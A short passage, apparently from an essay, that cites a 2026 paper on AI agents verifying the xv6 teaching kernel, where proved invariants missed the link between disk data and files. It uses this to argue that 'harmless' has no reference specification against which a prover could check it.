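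*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a similar experience with AI agents that verified xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The agents first found invariants that were enough to prove that the kernel never hits certain fatal errors. But these invariants did not connect the data on the disk to the files and directories it represents, so the researchers had to change the specifications.

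In both cases, people knew what the software should do and could recognise a poor specification. Nobody has a comparable reference for "harmless", so we can't use a better prover to check whether we have specified it correctly.
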